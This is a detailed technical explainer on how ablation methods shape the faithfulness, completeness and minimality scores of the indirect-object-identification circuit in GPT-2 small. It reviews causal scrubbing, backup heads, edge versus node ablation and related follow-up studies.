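In a forum discussion about methods for testing circuits, a commenter asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as an approximation to resample ablation that takes less compute. One of the post's authors replied that resampling takes no more compute, since both methods replace activations with other values. The author added that one reason to prefer mean ablation is that a resample biases the model toward one particular corrupt output.

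The commenter then explained that the compute-heavy version runs the model with every possible replacement and averages the results, which gives the expected value of f(x, y) from above. On this view, a mean ablation and a single resample are both attempts to estimate that quantity with less compute. A single resample is right on average but noisy. Mean ablation is less noisy, but the curvature of the model biases it, and using more sentences does not remove that bias.

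Noise is a minor problem for a score like the 87%, which is already an average over many IOI sentences. An experimenter can draw one new ABC sentence for each IOI sentence, and the individual errors will largely cancel. Only someone who wants a reliable result for each sentence needs the full set of runs. Avoiding extra runs is therefore a weak reason to prefer averages in the faithfulness test. A better reason would be that the experimenter wants to study the state with averages inserted, which depends on what they mean by removing a head.

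The choice matters more in some experiments than in others. *Successor Heads* (2023) studied heads that promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday", and broke down their loss-reducing effect by behavior. Succession accounted for 27% of the total effect with mean ablation and 30% with resampling, while copying accounted for 8.4% and 6.2%. Replacing one head leaves most of the model intact, so this close agreement is weak evidence about a test that replaces almost every head.

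*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares replacements for finding backup heads on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.753 with means and 0.691 with resamples, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The paper's own method, which accounts for other ablated heads, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across all four replacements tested. Here the design of the experiment mattered more than the choice of replacement. However, the means came from IOI prompts and pooled all token positions, so they were much cruder than those of Wang and colleagues.

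### Causal scrubbing applied to the IOI circuit

Variengien applied causal scrubbing to the IOI circuit after the paper came out and reported the results in an online comment. Causal scrubbing turns a hypothesis about a model into a set of replacements that should preserve the model's behavior if the hypothesis is true. It can also give each path through the model its own copy of a component, so a head can pass its real output to one receiver and a resampled output to another.

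The paths in the circuit received the correct sentence. All other paths received a sentence from the same template with a random subject and indirect object. This description mentions no third name, so the replacement sentences apparently still repeated a name, unlike ABC sentences.

Variengien ran two versions, which differed in how many paths they left intact:

| Version | Paths left intact | Logit difference (mean ± standard deviation) | Share of original |
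|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | Connections between circuit heads, split by query, key, value and position, with all MLPs allowed along the way | 1.854 ± 2.127 | 50% ± 57 |
| Stricter | Only direct interactions between circuit heads, plus a specified set of paths from the token encodings into them | 0.831 ± 2.127 | 22% ± 64 |

In the stricter version, for example, the Name Mover Heads could read the names at IO and S1 only through the first MLP. The identical standard deviations look like a mistake, since the percentages beside them differ.

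The results vary widely between individual sentences, but the averages are less uncertain. With 100 samples, the looser version's average of 1.854 has a standard error of about 2.127/√100 = 0.21, so it is clearly below the 3.10 from the original test. At 1.854, the correct name is about 6 times as likely as the other, compared with 22 times at 3.10. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, the scrubbed model would prefer the wrong name on about 20% of sentences, whereas the intact model does so on 0.7%.

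Variengien did not know what caused the spread but suspected that different names trigger different structures inside the model. The intact model's logit difference also varies, with a standard deviation of around 30% of its mean. The spread after scrubbing was nearly twice as large, though one would expect random replacement sentences to cause some increase.

The drop from 87% to 50% is not due to resampling alone. Resampling is more destructive, but Variengien also pointed out that causal scrubbing selects paths, whereas the original test selects nodes. In the original test, a Name Mover Head at END can read the Induction Heads' correct output at S2 directly. The proposed circuit sends that information through the S-Inhibition Heads, so causal scrubbing cuts the direct route.

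Both versions resample, but restricting the paths further lowered the score from 50% to 22%. This drop of 28 percentage points occurred with no change in the replacement method, so the step from nodes to paths could account for much of the earlier drop of 37 points.

Variengien was left less confident in the explanation than the 87% had suggested, but not enough to strongly question the paper's claims. He thought the circuit was probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small does the task, although many other paths also matter and are hard to describe briefly. Isolating the effect of resampling would require keeping the original 26 heads and the node-based test, and changing only the replacement value. Miller and colleagues later made this comparison.

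## How did the ablations decide which heads were counted as part of the circuit?

The faithfulness test starts with a finished list of 26 heads, which Wang and colleagues compiled by hand. They replaced the outputs of heads and kept the ones whose replacement changed the logit difference most. The replacement activations therefore affected which heads were included in the circuit before anyone measured its faithfulness.

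### Working backwards from the output

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked back towards the input. At each step, they used path patching with ABC sentences to find heads that directly influence a part of the model they had already identified. The first such part was the residual stream at END, just before the model turns it into logits. Replacing what heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 send there caused a large drop in the logit difference, so these heads push the model's output towards the correct name. Replacing what 10.7 and 11.10 send caused a large increase, so these two push the output away from it.

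Path patching showed only that these five heads matter. To find out what they do, Wang and colleagues looked at where the heads attend and what they write. The more 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attended to a name, the more strongly they wrote that name to the output, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 sentences, so Wang and colleagues called them Name Mover Heads. The other two heads scored 98% on the same copying test once the sign of their output was reversed, compared with 12% for an average head.

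The next question was what makes the Name Mover Heads attend to Mary and not to John. Another head can influence them through their queries, their keys (which the queries are compared with) or their values (the content they copy). Wang and colleagues set the values aside because these heads seemed simply to copy names. They also set the keys aside, because Mary's name comes too early in the sentence for its keys to carry much information about the task. That left the queries at END, and patching the paths into them turned up the four S-Inhibition Heads. The rest of the search went the same way:

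| Receiver | Position of the patched heads | Heads found |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | END | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Queries of the Name Mover Heads | END | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Values of the S-Inhibition Heads | S2 | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 |
| Keys of the S-Inhibition Heads | S2 | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 |
| Keys of the Induction Heads | S1+1 | 2.2, 4.11 |
| Logits, with the Name Mover Heads knocked out | END | The eight Backup Name Mover Heads |

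Some of these heads were easier to classify than others. Wang and colleagues call 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are less clear. Head 5.8, for instance, gives S1+1 less than 0.1 of its attention. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 raise the logit difference through the values of the S-Inhibition Heads but appear to lower it through the keys.

This search can find only heads whose output on an IOI sentence differs from their output on the matching ABC sentence. The experimenter also has to judge the difference large enough to count. Wang and colleagues picked the heads that stood out at each step and stated a numerical cutoff only for the backup heads.

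### Heads that joined after a knockout

Since every class contained several heads with similar functions, Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any others by knocking out all three Name Mover Heads at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18.

The same three heads had large effects under path patching, which holds all the other heads at their stored outputs, so no other head can compensate. A knockout lets the later heads recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream, and some of them then contribute more toward the correct name, which makes the measured effect smaller.

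Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching with the Name Mover Heads knocked out. Heads that had contributed only slightly before were now the main contributors. They excluded any already in another class and counted the eight with effects above 2% as backup heads. They say they chose this cutoff "arbitrarily" and that the exact choice of backup heads doesn't change the circuit's behavior much.

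These eight heads, almost a third of the circuit, were included only because of an ablation. They do little to move Mary's name to the output on an ordinary sentence, so path patching the intact model alone would have produced a circuit with 18 heads.

The name "backup" also fits some of the Backup Name Mover Heads better than others. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as Name Mover Heads 9.6 and 9.9, and one layer before the third, 10.0. Heads in the same layer all read the same input, so knocking out the Name Mover Heads cannot change the outputs of 9.0 and 9.7. If their effect on the logits grows, the cause must be a change in how the MLPs and the final normalisation process those outputs. Head 9.7 also attends to S2 and writes negatively, which one would not expect from a substitute Name Mover Head.

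*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how the heads' direct contributions to the logit difference change when zeros replace the Name Mover Heads:

| Heads | Contribution in the intact model | Contribution after the knockout |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Mover Heads | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 Backup Name Mover Heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| All 133 others | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The published backup heads add 1.11 and the remaining heads add 1.16, so the backups account for about half of the compensation. Part of the rest probably comes from the Negative Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues found that these heads opposed the correct answer less after the knockout, and that head 10.7 began to support it.

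The overall logit difference in that experiment fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%. This is about twice the 5% drop that Wang and colleagues reported with ABC averages, but the two experiments used different prompts as well as different replacement values, so either could account for the larger drop. The result does show that the compensation isn't limited to ablation with averages.

The backup heads also respond gradually. When the experimenters scaled the Name Mover Heads' outputs down to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of their normal size, the average size of the backup heads' outputs rose by 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%. An ablation baseline that leaves some of the name information in place should therefore increase the backup heads' outputs less, and fewer of them might then pass a fixed cutoff.

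Because of this compensation, ablating heads separately understates their combined effect. The reductions in logit difference from ablating each of the eleven heads (three Name Mover Heads and eight backups) alone sum to 0.67, but ablating all eleven together reduces it by 1.30.

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026), a set of tests for methods that predict the effects of interventions, used these eleven heads and the two negative heads. Erramilli replaced the outputs of ablated heads with their averages at the final token over reference prompts with the same template. To check the set-up, Erramilli ablated whole groups of heads and reproduced the known backup effect. In the main experiment, Erramilli measured the effects of ablating 160 combinations of heads and tried to predict the effects of 320 new ones.

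Predictions made by adding up a fixed effect for each head were off by 0.486 logits on average. Allowing for interactions between the three groups reduced the error to 0.395. A single interaction between the Name Mover Heads and the negative heads gave about the same error, 0.394, so the improvement is not specific evidence about the backups. It does confirm that a head's measured importance depends on which other heads are ablated.

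### Is the list complete?

Wang and colleagues recognise that backups make faithfulness a weak test. They imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. A researcher who found only one would get a perfect faithfulness score and miss half the mechanism.

They therefore added a test for completeness. It removes a set of heads K from the circuit C and the same set from the full model M, and compares the results. For every K in the circuit, the incompleteness score

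$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. With K empty, this is the faithfulness gap of 0.46. In the imagined model, removing the one known circuit leaves nothing in C but a working copy in M, so the score is large and exposes the omission.

To compute F(M∖K), the experimenter ablates the heads in K and leaves the rest of the model intact, so any remaining head can compensate. To compute F(C∖K), the experimenter also replaces every head outside the circuit with its ABC average, so only the remaining circuit heads can compensate. A large difference between the two values can therefore reveal backup heads missing from the circuit.

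A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample some of them. They tried ten random sets and each class of heads, and all of these gave small scores. They then built sets by a greedy search, which at each step drew ten of the remaining heads at random and removed whichever had the largest effect. This produced scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. This percentage measures the gap between the circuit and the model, and only by coincidence equals the circuit's headline score. A gap this large would occur if, for example, the circuit had no preference for either name while the model kept 87% of its original preference.

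All four sets listed in the paper mix heads from different classes. One consists of 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2. Wang and colleagues could not interpret such mixtures, so the test shows that the circuit is missing something but not what. The true maximum incompleteness may also be higher than the search found. According to the pseudocode, the search picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score, which may not be the one that most increases incompleteness.

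### Does every head on the list belong there?

The opposite mistake would be to include heads that do nothing. The minimality test asks, for each head v, whether removing it matters once some other set K is already gone:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The experimenter may choose a different K for each head. This is reasonable for backups, whose importance shows only when other heads are absent. Every head on the list reached at least 1% of the full model's logit difference. Some of the results were:

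| Head tested | Other heads already removed | Before | After | Change as a share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The other Duplicate Token Heads | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 5.5 | The other Induction Heads | 2.12 | 0.97 | 32% |
| 10.7 | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| 9.9 | None | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 9.6 | 9.9 and 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 9.0 | The other name movers and the negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

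As noted earlier, the row for 9.9 starts from 2.62, although the faithfulness gap implies 3.10 for the intact circuit. This is probably not a misprint in one cell, because other rows also fit 2.62 better. Removing 11.10 alone gives 3.13, removing 10.7 alone gives 3.27, and removing both gives 4.07. If the circuit starts at 2.62, the separate removals add 0.51 and 0.65, which is plausible given that removing both adds 1.45. If it starts at 3.10, the separate removals add only 0.03 and 0.17, even though removing both adds 0.97.

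Wang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. They may have used a different sample of sentences or an earlier version of the circuit. The table's numbers can probably be compared with each other, since they seem to come from the same setup, but they shouldn't be compared directly with 3.10.

The minimality test is also lenient because it takes the absolute value of the change, so a head passes whether its removal lowers or raises the logit difference. Negative heads need this rule to pass, but head 9.6 also passes this way. With the other two Name Mover Heads gone, removing 9.6 raised the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11, even though 9.6 is supposed to copy the correct name.

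Each head also has millions of possible sets K, and only one of them has to give a noticeable change. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 reached a 1% change only in a circuit that had already lost most of its preference for the correct name. Wang and colleagues don't report the same search for heads outside the circuit, so it is unclear how unusual a 1% change is.

### A smaller circuit with a smaller gap

For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a smaller "naive circuit" of 13 heads, half as many as in the full circuit. It contains the Name Mover Heads, the S-Inhibition Heads, the Previous Token Heads, two Induction Heads and two Duplicate Token Heads, but no Backup or Negative Name Mover Heads.

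The naive circuit has a faithfulness gap of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it is closer to the model by Wang and colleagues' own measure, though they call the two comparable. If they had chosen heads by faithfulness, the published circuit would have had only the naive circuit's 13 heads.

The likely reason is that the omissions partly cancel. In the minimality results, leaving out the two negative heads brings the circuit's logit difference to 4.07, above the full model's 3.56. With the negative heads already removed, leaving out 5.9 lowers it by 0.74, and leaving out 5.8 lowers it by 0.24. The naive circuit lacks the negative heads and two of the Induction Heads, presumably the fuzzy heads 5.8 and 5.9, so it can end up near 3.56 without working much like the model. A small gap between average logit differences therefore doesn't show that the list of heads is correct.

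The completeness test favors the larger circuit. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the full model did much better than the naive circuit, as expected if the circuit lacked backups. The 26-head circuit passed these checks. Under the greedy search, however, both circuits had similarly high incompleteness scores, so the case for adding the other 13 heads depends on the milder versions of the test.

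### Changing other words finds other heads

Path patching with ABC sentences changes all three names at once. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested whether a different corruption would have identified different heads. They reversed Wang and colleagues' approach by running GPT-2 small on a corrupted sentence, restoring one head's output from the original sentence at all positions, and measuring how much of the correct behavior returned. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads.

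In the main experiment, they corrupted only the name at S2, over 500 prompts. One method replaced it with the indirect object, so that "John gave" became "Mary gave" and the sentence remained a normal IOI sentence with the opposite answer. The other added strong random noise to the encoding of that name. With the probability of the correct name as the measure, the two methods detected these heads:

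| Class | Name replaced | Noise added |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover Heads | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction Heads | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each method found six of the 13 heads, but the two sets differed. The results were closer when using the logit difference, with both methods finding the same number of Name Mover, S-Inhibition, negative and Induction Heads. Every head they detected was already on the published list, which gives that list some support. But neither method would have recovered the circuit, since both missed most of the Name Mover Heads. Zhang and Nanda concluded that the original study had needed both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

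Noise also reversed the apparent role of Duplicate Token Head 0.10, making it seem to hurt performance. Zhang and Nanda found that under noise the head largely stopped attending from S2 to S1, possibly because it is in the first layer and reads the noisy encoding directly.

The noise also affected later parts of the circuit. On normal sentences, the Name Mover Heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the indirect object. With noise, they gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the values of the S-Inhibition Heads fully repaired the logit difference when a name had been replaced, but recovered only 49% of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda take this as tentative evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism and doesn't just remove information. They recommend replacing names where possible.

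The choice of which words to corrupt matters at least as much. When Zhang and Nanda changed S1 and IO and left S2 alone, almost all their techniques found all three Name Mover Heads. They suggest that each corruption traces different information. Replacing S2 with the indirect object changes both which name is the answer and where that name appears. Replacing S1 and IO changes the names but not their positions, so it highlights the heads that handle the names themselves. ABC sentences alter both the names and the repetition, which may help explain why Wang and colleagues could use them at every stage of their search.

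The effect of the choice of sentences also depends on the measure of success. In a corrupted run with ABC names, the original indirect object has a probability of only 0.0005. Restoring a negative head should lower that probability, but it can hardly go any lower, so Zhang and Nanda detected neither of the two negative heads. They detected both when they used the logit difference with the same sentences. If Wang and colleagues had judged their heads by probability in an experiment of this kind, they might have left 10.7 and 11.10 out of the circuit.

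### Finding backups by comparing two ablations

Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time can miss backup heads. Suppose a backup head contributes nothing while the Name Mover Heads work and fully replaces them when they fail. Ablating only that head would have no effect, and neither would ablating a head with no role at all, so no choice of replacement value could distinguish the two.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* deals with this by ablating each head twice. The experimenter first ablates a candidate head u in the intact model and records the change in the logits, δz_u. The experimenter then ablates a known set S, here the three Name Mover Heads, and measures how much the logits change when u goes too. This second change is δz_{u|S}. The score is the growth in the size of the effect:

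$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

The function 𝓔 measures size as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each word by its original probability, and averages this over the prompts. It excludes any change that shifts all logits equally, since that would not affect the model's predictions. Computing it also doesn't require specifying which name is correct. A silent backup gets a high score, while a useless head gets zero. A head that matters equally in both situations also gets zero, because the subtraction removes the importance it already had.

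The paper ranks the 141 heads other than the Name Mover Heads and checks how high the eight published backups rank. It measures this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Replacement | Single ablation | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
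| Resample | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random values with matching mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

With single ablations, the replacement value makes a large difference, and replacing with zeros does only slightly better than chance. The conditional score, however, varies by only 0.033. For the random replacements, the experimenters drew one value per head and used it in both situations, so separate draws don't add noise to the comparison.

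The result depends mostly on comparing the heads before and after the Name Mover Heads are removed. Measuring them only after the removal gives an AUC of 0.758 with zero ablation. The result also depends on which heads are removed. When the experimenters removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so general disruption does not explain the result.

Even with an AUC of 0.94, the ranking leaves a good deal of uncertainty about which heads belong in the circuit. Only four of the eight published backups are among the eight highest-ranked heads, and about six are among the top 20. The method also works only if someone has already identified the Name Mover Heads.

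The test is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by knocking out the Name Mover Heads, which gives an advantage to a ranking based on the same knockout. The paper therefore builds another reference set from attention, copying ability and direct contributions, all measured in the intact model. This set has five backups, three of which are on the published list; the other two are heads 11.1 and 11.6. On this set, the conditional score reaches 0.983 and single ablation reaches 0.444.

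Backups can also be identified without ablation. Ranking heads by how much they attend from END to the indirect object gives an AUC of 0.96 on the published list. This method requires knowing beforehand that name movers attend to that position, but it suggests that the backups share a recognisable structure and are not just a by-product of the knockout. The evidence that they take over from the name movers still depends on the ablation.

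The experimenters removed the Name Mover Heads and froze the eight published backup heads at their normal outputs so that they could not respond to the removal. Freezing them lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads with the highest conditional scores instead lowered it by 0.90, even though only half of them are published backups.

The paper also compares how much the full model and a circuit each lose when the Name Mover Heads are removed. The two losses differ by 0.47 logits when the circuit has no backups. Adding the published backups reduces the difference to 0.30, and adding the eight highest-scoring heads instead reduces it to 0.24. Adding heads chosen only for their large effects after the knockout reduces it to 0.18, although only one of those heads is a published backup.

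The selections rank differently when each is knocked out along with the Name Mover Heads. The result should resemble a knockout of the published backups. The highest-scoring heads come closest of these selections, with an average difference of 0.99 logits per prompt. The heads chosen for large effects differ by 1.71, more than the 1.24 for heads picked at random.

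## How does the 87% score change when the ablation is changed?

Wang and colleagues ran their faithfulness test in one form. Miller and colleagues kept the published circuit but varied the test. Almost every variation changed the score, and in one the circuit seemed to do the task much better than the whole model.

### Six choices, one combination

Miller and colleagues define an ablation by six choices. The table shows what the original test used and what they varied for the IOI circuit.

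| Choice | Options | Original test | Varied for IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads and MLPs, a head's separate inputs, neurons, sparse features | Heads | No |
| Type of component | Node, edge, branch | Node | Node or edge |
| Replacement value | Zeros, noise, mean, resample | Mean | Mean or resample |
| Token positions | All, or those the circuit specifies | Specified | Both |
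| Direction | Destroy information in a normal run, or restore it in an altered run | Destroy | No |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside | No |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination.

What counts as a good result depends on both the direction and the set. In a normal run, performance should hold up if the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit, and collapse if the experimenter ablates the circuit. In a run on an altered sentence, restoring the circuit's original activations should bring back the correct answer, and restoring everything else should not.

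Testing whether a circuit preserves performance can be stricter than testing whether it restores performance. When the experimenter restores a circuit head's output in an altered run, every later head can read it, so information from the original sentence can reach the logits through connections outside the circuit. Ablating every connection outside the circuit in a normal run prevents this.

### Nodes, edges and branches

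Suppose a model has three heads, A, B and C, in successive layers. A outputs 1 on the original sentence and 0 on the reference sentence. B passes on what it receives from A. C doubles what it receives from B, subtracts what it receives from A, and outputs the result as the model's logit difference. On the original sentence, the intact model's logit difference is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. A researcher proposes the circuit A → B → C.

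Node ablation replaces the outputs of all heads outside the circuit. The circuit here includes every head, so the ablation changes nothing, the logit difference stays at 1, and the circuit scores 100%. This score doesn't show whether the circuit's connections are correct.

Edge ablation replaces only what one component sends to another. The connection from A to C is outside the proposed circuit, so C receives the reference value 0 along it, while B still receives A's real output. The logit difference becomes 2 × 1 − 0 = 2, and the circuit scores 200%. If C added A's output instead of subtracting it, the intact model's logit difference would be 3 and the circuit would score 67%, so omitting the connection can raise or lower the score.

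A branch is a whole path from the input to the output. Branch ablation is useful when two paths share a connection. Suppose that B reads both A's output and the sentence itself, and writes both to C and directly to the output. A researcher claims that what B gets from A matters only through C, and that what B gets directly from the sentence matters only through B's direct route to the output. Edge ablation would cut nothing here, because every connection involved belongs to the circuit. Branch ablation gives each path its own copy of B, so the researcher can send C a copy computed with A's real output but a reference value for everything else.

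Causal scrubbing works on branches, which takes a lot of compute. At each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip the layer. That makes 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths, not counting MLPs and token positions. Miller and colleagues left branches out of their experiments because of the compute required.

### Testing the connections

Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues described their circuit as heads joined by particular connections but tested it by ablating heads. The test therefore left in place the shortcuts between heads that causal scrubbing removes, such as a direct connection from the Induction Heads to a Name Mover Head.

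Going by layer and token position, the 26 heads allow 290 direct connections from one head to a later one. The node test leaves all of them in place, including those outside the proposed circuit. The 87% score therefore applies to a more densely connected circuit than the one in the paper's diagram.

Miller and colleagues tested all eight combinations of node or edge ablation, mean or resample ablation, and specified or all token positions. Each time, they ran the model on IOI sentences and ablated the parts outside the circuit. They report medians over individual sentences, whereas the 87% is a ratio of two averages, so the figures are not quite comparable.

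Edge ablation gave much higher scores than node ablation. At the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. The researchers call this concerning because this version of the test best represents what the original study claimed. In their online summary, they give the score as close to 150%. For a sentence with a logit difference of 3.56 in the intact model, a score of 150% would mean a difference of 5.34, making the correct name about 209 times as likely as the wrong one, compared with 35 times in the intact model.

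This result fits poorly with Variengien's causal scrubbing experiments, where restricting the paths lowered the score from 50% to 22%. It also weakens the suggestion that switching from nodes to paths explains much of the drop from 87% to 50%, since a similar switch raised the score here. Among other differences between the two sets of experiments, Variengien's replacement sentences apparently still repeated a name, so they could carry a misleading position signal into every ablated path, which ABC sentences don't. No experiment has separated the effect of this signal from the effect of the paths.

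### Averages against single sentences

Resampling from the ABC distribution gave lower scores than averaging over it. The difference was statistically significant for node ablation (t-test, p = 0.00001) but not for edge ablation.

Unlike Variengien's experiments, the node comparison changes only the replacement value and keeps the circuit and the kind of test the same. It supports his remark that resampling is more destructive than mean ablation for this circuit, but the p-value does not measure how much more destructive.

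Miller and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in two other circuits. One helps a four-layer model complete the documentation of Python functions with the name of the next argument. Its scores under edge ablation were much higher with averages than with resampling. The other helps Pythia 2.8B, a larger language model, recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball.

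The sports task shows how the replacement value can change the bottom of the scale. Ablating the entire model with averages gave an accuracy of about 33%, as expected from guessing among three sports. Resampling, which used activations from a sentence about an athlete in a different sport, gave 0% because those activations favored a particular wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. This did not refute the circuit's discoverers, who had set out to find where the model recalls the sport rather than to isolate a complete circuit.

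Mean ablation sometimes gives a lower score than resampling. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) selects circuits with interchange ablation, a form of resampling in which every removed connection carries its activation from a corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation, a 64-connection documentation circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-connection one in Llama-3.2-3B both scored 0.00, though another 512-connection circuit, in Llama-3.2-1B, still scored 0.92. In the same paper, circuits whose scores hold up when the ablation method changes generally keep most of the model's connections, which is consistent with scores depending more on the method when the experimenter ablates more of the model.

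The IOI test ablates almost every head at almost every position, so we should expect its score to be sensitive to the choice of ablation. The collapse under mean ablation also suggests that a circuit may score best under the ablation method used to find it. This cannot fully explain the IOI circuit's results, because Wang and colleagues found most of its heads by path patching with single sentences, yet the circuit scores higher when the ablation uses averages.

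Later researchers have started to measure this dependence. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares the effects of fixed sets of heads under removal and under patching in two directions, without assuming that one circuit is correct for every method.

### Which token positions to ablate

The original test lets each circuit head run normally at only one position, but an experimenter can instead let these heads run normally at every position. On the fourteen-token example about Mary and John, this leaves 26 × 14 = 364 head outputs intact instead of 26.

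Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score consistently fell when its heads also ran normally at unlisted positions, even though this left more of the model intact. On balance, the heads' activity at those positions must reduce the preference for the correct name, at least when the other heads are ablated. The Python documentation circuit's score instead fell when they ablated its heads at unlisted positions, which they took as a sign that the circuit contributes significantly there.

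Prompts that repeat both names show more clearly what position-specific ablation can hide. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani and colleagues tested the published circuit on prompts that mention the indirect object two or three times. The three-step algorithm should fail on these prompts because it would discard both names.

The intact model does find such prompts harder. In the original study's version, its average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. The circuit, however, did better than the model:

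| Prompts | Circuit's score relative to the model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 0.895 |
| Indirect object mentioned twice | 1.285 |
| Indirect object mentioned three times | 2.586 |

The first score is close to the original 87%. The ablation is a simpler explanation for the other two scores than the possibility that the circuit generalises better than its algorithm allows.

The intact model can detect the second "Mary" as a repeated name in the same way it detects the second "John". Wang and colleagues had already noticed that the S-Inhibition Heads attend to both. The published circuit has no heads at the position of the second "Mary", because ordinary IOI sentences have no such position. The test therefore ablates every head there. The later heads in the circuit still receive the signal that John is a repeat but not the matching signal about Mary, so they favor Mary much as they would on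 an ordinary sentence.

Nainani and colleagues call this effect "S2 Hacking". To trace it, they compared each head's attention to particular tokens in the circuit and in the intact model. They also restored the paths that carry competing information from the second "Mary", which added ten connections to the circuit. The circuit then scored 0.765 and no longer outperformed the model.

So the unexpected success comes from ablating heads at unlisted positions. The score also rises partly because the model performs worse, which makes the ratio's denominator smaller.

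### Scores above 100% and below zero

The test is supposed to measure how closely the circuit resembles the model, so a circuit that scores 150% is as far from the model as one that scores 50%.

Experiments have established two ways for the IOI circuit to score higher than the full model, both of which ablate something that normally works against the correct answer. Leaving out the Negative Name Mover Heads raised the circuit's logit difference to 4.07, or 114% of the full model's. Ablating the position of the second "Mary" removed evidence against the correct name.

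The high scores under edge ablation may have a similar cause, but Miller and colleagues do not show what it is. If the proposed circuit leaves out connections that lower the logit difference, cutting them will raise it, as in the example with heads A, B and C. The connections from the Name Mover Heads to the Negative Name Mover Heads are one candidate. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the Name Mover Heads, the negative heads lowered the logit difference less, so cutting only these connections might have the same effect. Testing this would require restoring those connections and checking whether the score falls towards 100%.

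A result from another task makes the general explanation more plausible. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) examines garden-path sentences, which are easy to misread at first. One of its circuits has a faithfulness of 3.48, and the paper suggests that the circuit lacks many features that support the misreading. Lowering the threshold for including features moved the score slowly, though not steadily, towards 1.

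However, adding components does not always bring a score closer to the model's. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies a similar test to how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Its score is the margin by which the model prefers the correct label. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the intact model's margin. With resampling, a later set of 189 heads exceeded the intact margin by 0.89 on one kind of label and 1.26 on another. With averages, it exceeded the margin by 0.93 and 1.62. Random sets of heads fell well short of the intact model, so the overshoot does not come from ablation alone.

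The choice of reference prompts also affected the results in that study, which stores each prompt under two pairs of labels. Mixing the pairs in the reference set, or resampling from the same prompt under the other pair, moved the results by up to 1 in either direction on the same scale, which is comparable to the overshoot.

A score below 0% normally means that the ablated model prefers the wrong name. This depends on where the scale starts. Miller and colleagues put zero at a logit difference of zero. Many later studies put it at the score of an empty circuit, where the experimenter has ablated everything. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the formula

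$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, G the full model and ∅ the empty circuit. On this scale, a negative score means that the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model.

With ABC averages, the empty circuit's expected logit difference is zero, so the two scales agree on average. They disagree when the replacement activations come from a sentence with the opposite answer. If the full model's difference is 3.56 and the empty circuit's is −3.56, a circuit with no preference between the names would score 0% on the scale that Miller and colleagues use and 50% on the other. A circuit with the original study's difference of 3.10 would score 87% and 94%, respectively.

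### How many sentences go into the average

Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's score rose steadily with the number of ABC sentences in the average. They estimated that the original test used about seven per template, and they used 100 ABC prompts in their own grid of eight tests. The grid therefore does not exactly repeat the original test, even where it also uses nodes, averages and specified positions.

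Dividing 100 sentences among 15 templates gives about seven per template. In their online summary, the researchers note that an official implementation of the IOI experiments divides the requested number of sentences in this way, apparently by oversight. The original experiments used different code, but they think it likely that it included the same step. They also report that about four sentences were enough to reproduce the 87%.

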